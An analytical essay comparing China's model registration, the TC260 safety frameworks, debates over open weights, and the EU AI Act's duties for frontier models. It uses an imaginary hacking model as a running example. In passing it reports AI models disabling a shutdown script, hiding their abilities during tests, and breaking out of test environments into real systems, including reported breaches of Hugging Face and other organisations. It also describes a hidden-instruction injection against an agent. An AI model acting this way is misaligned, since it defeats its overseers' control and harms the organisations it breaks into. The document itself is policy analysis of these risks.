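Kristy Loke, one of four analysts in Graylin and colleagues, points out that DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all emerged under the registration system. This is good evidence that registration has not stopped Chinese companies from competing, but much weaker evidence about whether their models are safe.

The third official argument is that openness spreads the benefits of AI. A hospital or university in a poor country can download a Chinese open-weight model and adapt it without an American company's permission. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. Openness can also help cyber defenders in rich countries. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's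 GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's models because American models had refused to help.

China gains influence by releasing open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes the law professor Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". These countries may still be better off with the models.

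### How a company registers a model

Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns Heron, the imaginary model that is good at hacking, and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot. The company must follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued in July 2023.

The Measures cover anyone who provides generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must register any service that has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning it could influence what large numbers of people think or do. Regulators read the phrase broadly enough to include general chatbots, so Heron's developer has to register. A travel company that later builds a booking assistant on the registered model can use a shorter procedure with its provincial office.

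The developer then assesses its own service, or hires someone to do so, and writes a report of more than 100 pages. In February 2024, the standards committee TC260 issued a technical document setting out what the report must cover. A similar national standard took effect in November 2025.

Under the 2024 document, assessors first read a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96 per cent of which must be free of illegal or harmful material. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. They draw these questions from the developer's question bank, which must contain at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, ranging from subversion and ethnic hatred to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy.

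Assessors also test which questions Heron refuses. They ask at least 300 forbidden questions, and Heron must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They then ask at least 300 permitted questions, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and Heron may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot decline to discuss China at all.

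The developer sends the report to the CAC's office in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords and instructions for data labelers. Provincial officials check the documents and try the model. If they are satisfied, they forward the application to the CAC in Beijing, which makes the final decision. This can take months. Heron can't launch without a registration number, although the Chinese name for the procedure, *bei'an*, suggests that the company is only putting its service on record.

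The CAC had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. Few of these can be frontier models.

The Chinese system is more transparent than the American one in at least one respect. Heron's developer can read the pass marks before it applies, whereas the American threshold for hacking is secret.

### What registration does not cover

Heron could pass all these tests without anyone discovering how well it hacks. The developer might include requests for malicious code among the questions that Heron must refuse, but nobody has to test whether the model can break into a practice network. The American benchmark measures only hacking, so it doesn't cover what the Chinese tests check.

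The Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Heron's developer could use the model internally for a year, to write software or help train a successor, or sell it only to customers abroad, without ever registering it. It also wouldn't have to register a model that is still being tested, like those that broke into Hugging Face. The Measures may not apply to a developer that releases Heron's weights but doesn't run a chatbot itself, because they regulate services.

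In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions finalised measures that cover some internal research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees to review their own projects before they proceed, though they can outsource the review to a service centre. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and a centre that did the first review can't do the second. Concordia AI expects the effect to depend on standards that government-backed institutes have yet to write, including what skills reviewers need.

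These gaps in the law matter less than they would in the United States, because Chinese officials can stop a company without a specific statute. Webster has no doubt that they could prevent a developer from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". But officials first have to know that a model is dangerous, and registration gives them no routine way to find out.

### Which agency does what

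Several bodies share responsibility for AI, and only some of them have power over companies.

| Body | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator and organ of the Communist Party | Registers public AI services, writes content rules and guides TC260's work on AI |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry ministry | Promotes the use of AI, warns about software flaws and oversees a think tank that tests models |
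| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning ministry | Helps run the national programme to spread AI through the economy |
| TC260 | National standards committee for cybersecurity | Writes technical standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Network of research and policy institutions | Connects Chinese safety researchers with foreign counterparts, without regulatory powers |

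Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, groups the ministries by whether they mainly want control or speed. Lee places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, in the first group, and the MIIT and NDRC in the second. The government's "AI+" programme aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee, who works for an American organisation concerned with competition with China, admits that the groups overlap. The MIIT helped issue the rules on labelling AI-generated content, for instance, and all the agencies answer to the same party leadership.

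TC260 created a working group for AI safety in March 2026. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own models. The vice-chairs include people from the national cybersecurity emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. Zhou's work at the laboratory means he knows how to evaluate a frontier model, but it also gives him an interest in standards that his laboratory can meet. Paul Triolo, another contributor to Graylin and colleagues, finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access to a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect registration.

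CnAISDA has a similar limitation. Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as Concordia AI reported in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese institute, because China often spreads such work over many organisations. This arrangement suits research and diplomacy but is less suitable for an urgent decision about a dangerous model, which would fall to the CAC or to leaders above it.

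### TC260's framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, separated risks within AI systems, such as biased data, from risks that arise when people use them. It already covered misuse and loss of control, but only briefly, in a long list of risks. TC260 wrote that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that a future system might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. On open weights, the framework mainly noted that flaws in one model could spread to others built on it.

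Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, has five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The level depends on where and how widely a system is used, and on how intelligent it is. TC260 also added a principle on preventing loss of control, and advice for each stage of a system's life. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes this as a move away from a static list of risks.

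The second version also treated open models as a danger in their own right. TC260 warned that they would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposed better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls unsatisfying. The criticism is right, because a criminal who retrains an open model to write malicious code is using the openness its developer allowed, not an inherited flaw.

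TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) focuses much more on agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. An agent might, for example, take a sensitive action because someone gave it too many permissions, or make bad decisions because an attacker had tampered with its memory. The framework also discusses robots and adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. A new section on hacking describes how an agent with a legitimate task might decide for itself to attack another computer.

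The passages on loss of control now draw on reported events. According to TC260, one model altered or disabled a script that would have shut it down, and others hid their abilities when they detected a test. It also reports that models broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case closely matches the breach of Hugging Face. In the preface, TC260 says AI is showing signs of improving itself, and people need to watch whether the pace and direction of progress will escape their control.

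TC260 sees risks in both open and closed models. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot repair every copy. With a closed model, the company designs the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to check them. TC260 also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, because they could interrupt China's supply. This fits the Chinese view that dependence on other countries is a security problem, though an American safety researcher would probably call it a trade dispute.

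No version of the AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. The law scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed for China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC guided the drafting of version 3.0 and that one of its technical centres took part.

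A voluntary document from TC260 can become binding in practice. Its 2024 requirements for chatbots were not law, but companies had to satisfy them to register. If the CAC added tests for deception or dangerous biological knowledge to the registration standard, developers would have to take those parts of the framework just as seriously.

### Rules for agents, but no general AI law

In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that officials responded within weeks. On 5 February the MIIT warned about insecure versions through its database of software flaws. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team explained that attackers could hide instructions in a web page and trick the agent into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster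 emblem. The manual drew more than a million views on a social network. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the program safely.

TC260 followed this with a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. The report mostly covers everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommends limits on how independently agents can act and ways for people to intervene. In July the CAC published an initiative on the global governance of agents. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina notes that its section on respecting different countries' models of governance is directed at developing countries more than at Washington.

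The agent policy therefore combines warnings, guidance and planned standards with official pressure to adopt agents quickly. In spring 2026 TC260 prioritised six of the eight standards for the next one to two years, so some may not appear until 2028. But the government wants adoption above 70 per cent by 2027, which means many organisations will have to choose and install their agents before the standards exist.

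China doesn't have a general AI law, which could require developers to test agents and report accidents. It has added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Scholars have drafted more ambitious laws. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor their models for "extreme safety risks" and take measures to prevent disasters, including ones that begin with a loss of control. A group at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" in April 2026 that would leave most details to later regulations. It would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and put extra duties on high-risk ones.

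In the same month, state media carried two articles against legislating, one of which said that conditions were "not ripe". The objection was that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. The Nanjing draft partly answers this, because a short law could set basic duties and leave the government free to revise the technical rules. Without such a law, China can regulate each new product quickly, but developers have no general duty to disclose what their unreleased models can do.

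### What officials mean by "safety"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and can cover anything from a faulty robot to a threat to Communist Party rule. Observers who attended the same conference in July 2026 formed different views of which meaning matters in practice.

Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that safety meant security and control of information. He heard comparatively little about biological or chemical weapons. Loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities, and developers generally treated safety as following government rules, which they already found burdensome. Some blamed American chip limits, which they said left them with less computing power for testing. They may be right about the shortage, but they have an obvious interest in getting the limits lifted.

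Triolo thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Triolo also saw a growing network of institutions studying how to test advanced models, and an important shift from treating safety as content moderation to treating it as an engineering problem.

Much of the difference between Graylin and Triolo comes from the evidence they used. Graylin looked at what regulators enforce and how companies respond, while Triolo looked mainly at research institutes and official language. The two kinds of evidence can differ. In 2025, for example, a think tank under the MIIT published test results only on factual errors and the security of AI-written code. In February 2026 it expanded its programme to include deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half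 of that year covered only part of the new programme.

The security services have their own priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. According to Lee, Chen first warned of hostile forces using fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and said a convincing fake of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slower AI development.

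Concordia AI has reported a steady increase in official attention to more extreme dangers. Its *AI Safety in China #24* covers a report on frontier AI from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report described risks to "even human survival". According to the headline of a September 2026 briefing in the same series, the CAC itself had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. Concordia AI isn't neutral, since it promotes international work on these risks and belongs to TC260's new working group. But Lee, who is more sceptical, also finds both dangers in the CAC's latest governance documents.

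Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a plausible explanation for the change. When Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced models as someone else's problem, and regulating applications seemed enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, they no longer can. She leaves open whether officials will act. Currently, a developer has more reason to worry about politically sensitive answers, which can put it out of business, than about dangerous abilities that registration doesn't test. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of abilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can release.

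### Should China restrict open weights?

The Chinese government checks chatbots for forbidden answers, yet it also encourages companies to publish open-weight models, which anyone can retrain to give those answers.

Cheung and Wang, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, explain why publishing model weights appeals to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models at their own expense, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to the models. The Chinese government, banks and armed forces can run the models offline on secret data, with no foreign supplier to cut them off. The United States currently has no legal tool to stop published weights from spreading.

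Companies also have commercial reasons to release open models. A manager at Zhipu said that foreign customers would not trust a Chinese company's closed service, so Zhipu had to offer open models to enter the American market at all. These reasons don't apply equally to every company. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed before returning to open weights with Qwen 3.8. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed.

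Webster thinks the party is unlikely to crack down on open models for fear that dissidents will use them to organise. A dissident could remove the political restrictions from a downloaded model, but would still have to reach people through Chinese platforms that verify identities and monitor posts.

Hacking is a more serious worry. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the best models at a threatening scale, and the United States already has better ones. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. The model is therefore too large for a laptop, but a criminal gang could rent enough chips to run it.

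In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good at hacking as American models, according to Axios. The model had found flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system. Zhipu presented it as a tool for defenders but acknowledged that it could not control how people changed the model after it published the weights. According to Concordia AI's headlines, Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and by late October Moonshot had curbed the offensive hacking abilities of its Kimi models.

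The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) concludes that limits on openness may now be necessary. Chinese scholars have proposed several. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested "tiered governance" at a roundtable held in May by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division. Under his proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it, while frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls. Developers would not normally publish core technology that affected national security, or would open it only to a restricted group. By late July the state broadcaster was explaining similar ideas to the public through a commentary account.

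Huang Li, another scholar, proposes a list of forbidden releases, which would bar developers from publishing weights that would help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. The rule on vulnerabilities could easily go too far, because defenders also need to find them. Read literally, it would have stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3. Chen's middle tier would let officials weigh the benefit to defenders against the danger.

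Any such scheme needs someone to measure a model's abilities before its developer publishes the weights, which registration does not do. Without that measurement, bans would be guesswork. Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have proposed a permanent centre for assessing open-source AI, where regulators, companies and safety experts would agree on methods and judge both how capable a model is and how far it is likely to spread.

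Beijing may think it has time to decide. Some Chinese experts told Webster that American developers will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first because they are ahead, which would give China a chance to block similar models before release. He estimates that the best American models are roughly six months ahead of the best open Chinese ones. The plan depends on American companies noticing the danger and disclosing it, and China will have less warning as its developers catch up. Blocking new releases would also do nothing about weights that are already public.

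Tiered governance had not become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in mid-August, but the commerce ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on their most advanced models. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI judged to be "not the end of open weight".

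## The European approach: binding duties for general-purpose models

Companies can offer a frontier model in the European Union without prior approval, but they must meet legal duties set out in advance. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them with fines and, in extreme cases, to take a model off the European market.

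### The case for public law

If a model helps an attacker break into a hospital's computers, the attack can hurt patients who never used the model. Those patients can't protect themselves by switching products, as a dissatisfied customer can, and they may never find out which model the attacker used. Supporters of binding law argue that people exposed to this danger should be able to limit it through their legislators, as they already do with medicines and aircraft.

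Publishing the rules in advance also helps companies. Anthropic had no published criteria to consult before American export controls forced it to withdraw two models in June 2026. A developer in Europe knows its duties and the maximum fine before it starts training, and it can ask the EU's Court of Justice to overturn a penalty.

The law also needs an enforcer that doesn't compete with the companies it supervises. A developer that judges its own model loses money if it decides to wait, and the chair of China's working group on AI safety standards runs a laboratory that trains its own models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for models, sells no models. The Commission does want European AI companies to grow and plans large computing centres to help them, so the office isn't perfectly neutral, but very few of those companies are near the frontier.

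### Duties for every general-purpose model

The Act sets two levels of duty for models, and the lower level covers models far below the frontier. Under Commission guidelines, described in its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ operations. The duties fall on the "provider", usually the developer that first offers the model on the EU market. This includes developers who give their models away, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

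*Article 53* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out four duties for developers of general-purpose models. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and show it to officials who ask. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have reserved their works. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

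Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes the weights of a frontier model therefore has the same duties in Europe as an American company that keeps its weights secret.

### Systemic risk and the added duties

The edition of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, includes the legal definition of systemic risk with *Article 55*. The Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

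The European Commission's *Article 51* sets out two ways a model can enter this higher level. It may have high-impact capabilities, which officials judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. Or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Because judging capabilities is slow and open to dispute, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim was to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing.

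Under Article 52, a developer whose model meets the test must notify the Commission, which keeps a public list of models with systemic risk. The developer can contest the classification. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, despite exceeding the threshold.

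Article 55 adds four duties to those in Article 53. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that may come from the model's development. It must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also secure the model and the hardware that runs it.

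### The arithmetic of the threshold

Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Suppose Heron, the imaginary hacking model, has 400 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens:

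6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵

Heron crossed the European threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than halfway through training. But it used only about a quarter of the compute that would bring it under the frontier laws of California and New York. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones. If Heron used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its total compute would be 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the presumption would not apply.

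The threshold can also miss a dangerous model whose abilities come from something other than a huge training run. For example, a second company could train a small model called Wren, with 30 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens that include many of Heron's answers. This technique, called distillation, could give Wren much of Heron's skill for 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the threshold. The company could then make Wren more dangerous without adding any training compute, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by connecting it to hacking tools.

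The Commission could still designate Wren as a model with systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice how capable it was. That is one reason for having a scientific panel that can raise an alert.

The threshold is also likely to cover harmless models. The experts who drafted the EU's safety code wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have the added duties, while some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures of capability and create a quick way for companies to contest the presumption. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, but the figure was still 10²⁵ in the text of 27 July 2026. Setting the threshold too low is safer than setting it too high only if the AI Office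 can dismiss harmless models quickly. Otherwise its staff will spend their time on appeals over models years behind the frontier.

### How a developer follows the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires "adequate" security and state-of-the-art testing without specifying what either involves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it over nine months with comments from developers and civil society. Two of its three chapters cover transparency and copyright. The third, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models.

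Suppose Heron's developer has signed the code and plans to launch in the EU on 1 October. It must write a safety and security framework that describes how it will assess risks and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next level of danger. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about Heron and at least two weeks before launch, so no later than 17 September. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

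The developer then identifies what could go wrong. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy or democratic processes. The list is broader than the American benchmark and covers the dangerous abilities that Chinese registration does not test.

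In the evaluations that follow, testers must try to bring out everything Heron can do, with at least the skill of the attackers the developer is worried about, and must reduce the chance that Heron hides its abilities. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless it searches early and finds none, or Heron is no more dangerous than a model that has already been through the process.

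The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it must have defined measurable capability levels, including at least one that Heron has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for flaws in the tests and for later improvements to the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. These safeguards might include filtering Heron's answers, giving access only to vetted users at first, or holding back the weights.

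The code separately commits developers to securing model weights. A developer must at least plan for insiders, including the model itself, and for a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects. The code does not expressly require protection against foreign intelligence services, although a frontier developer would have good reason to expect attacks from them. The security duties end once the developer publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

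By launch day the developer must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the decision to proceed and gives the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If officials think the developer is acting in good faith, it may send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, which for Heron would be 22 October. The developer must update the report if Heron's abilities change materially through more training, new tools or longer reasoning. It must therefore assess improvements that the compute threshold misses, but only in models already subject to these duties. For its most capable models, it must normally send an update at least every six months.

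After launch, the developer monitors how people use Heron and reports serious incidents. The reporting deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
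| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

California's reporting deadline is shorter when someone is in imminent danger, but the European code covers more kinds of incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's network without hurting anyone.

The remaining commitments cover how the company is run and what it publishes. Its board should oversee the risks, and the executive who monitors them should not also run research or product development. The company must not retaliate against employees who tell the authorities about systemic risks. It must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports, but only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

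The code's main weakness is that the developer sets its own levels of danger and decides whether its model is safe enough. California has the same problem. The European version is stricter because an official can read the unredacted reasoning, ask for more samples and, if necessary, test the model. These checks depend on officials who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

### Who signed

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

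Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. None of the main Chinese developers has signed it either.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still fulfil its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must report the measures it takes instead, and the Commission expects it to explain how they meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and the AI Office must review the code at least every two years.

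Signing the code is reasonable for a company that already tests its models, because it learns what officials will accept. Such a company may have to change little, so a long list of signatories is only modest evidence that the code has changed what companies do.

### The AI Office and its powers

The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models directly, through the AI Office. Much of the rest of the Act depends on national authorities, which have been slow to organise. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

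If officials doubted Heron's Model Report, they would normally begin with a "technical compliance dialogue" between engineers from both sides. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these talks a "first tool of choice". If the talks failed, officials could demand documents under Article 91 and access to Heron under Article 92, so that they or experts they appointed could test it. Under Article 93, they could require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model.

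The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of €900 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

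Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but only for newer models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply. Few of these older models will still be near the frontier by then.

The Office is small for the job. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40 in June 2026, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit a month later. The drafters of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the safety unit and 200 for enforcing the Act as a whole. They also wanted the Commission to hire faster and pay technical experts more, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, because the same people can work for the companies. The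 think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The Office does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In August the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would be its lead scientific adviser. The Commission also opened a confidential channel for people who work with developers to report violations.

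### The first use of the powers

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 first tested the European approach. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 31 July the Commission was already talking to both companies, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the first break-in from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

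On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

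The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping control and on AI systems that improve themselves (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

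Five days later Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. She didn't name the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under investigation. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office found insufficient.

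Requesting information is the mildest of the Commission's formal powers, and there is no public sign that it has yet fined a developer or forced one to change a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that would survive in court. The US government intervened within weeks of Trump's order, but it had no published rules to constrain it.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

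In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose stated purpose was simplification. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, a category separate from general-purpose models and based on what people use AI for, such as recruitment. It did not suspend the whole Act, as some people believed after news of the delay. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent.

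The duties for frontier models took effect on schedule. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and it has no marks in Article 51 or Article 53. The enforcement powers also began to apply on 2 August as planned.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, as presented on an independent legal website, cover new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The Office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as those inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It will therefore often supervise both a chatbot and the model behind it, though this gives a small office more work.

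### Does Europe regulate what it does not build?

Most of the added duties fall on foreign companies. Critics say the regulator doesn't understand the industry it is writing rules for. They have a point, since even the drafters of the safety chapter, who support the law, warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier AI development. A foreign developer that dislikes the rules can also launch late in Europe or not at all. Europeans would then go without the model, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them.

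Countries routinely regulate imported goods, and a European hospital is as exposed to a model that can hack from California as to one from Paris. Most of the leading American developers have signed the code, which suggests that they think the European market is worth complying for. The duties also give European officials access that they previously had to request as a favour. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, the EU's cybersecurity agency depended on the company's offer of access. Virkkunen said that requests for access would become binding in August.

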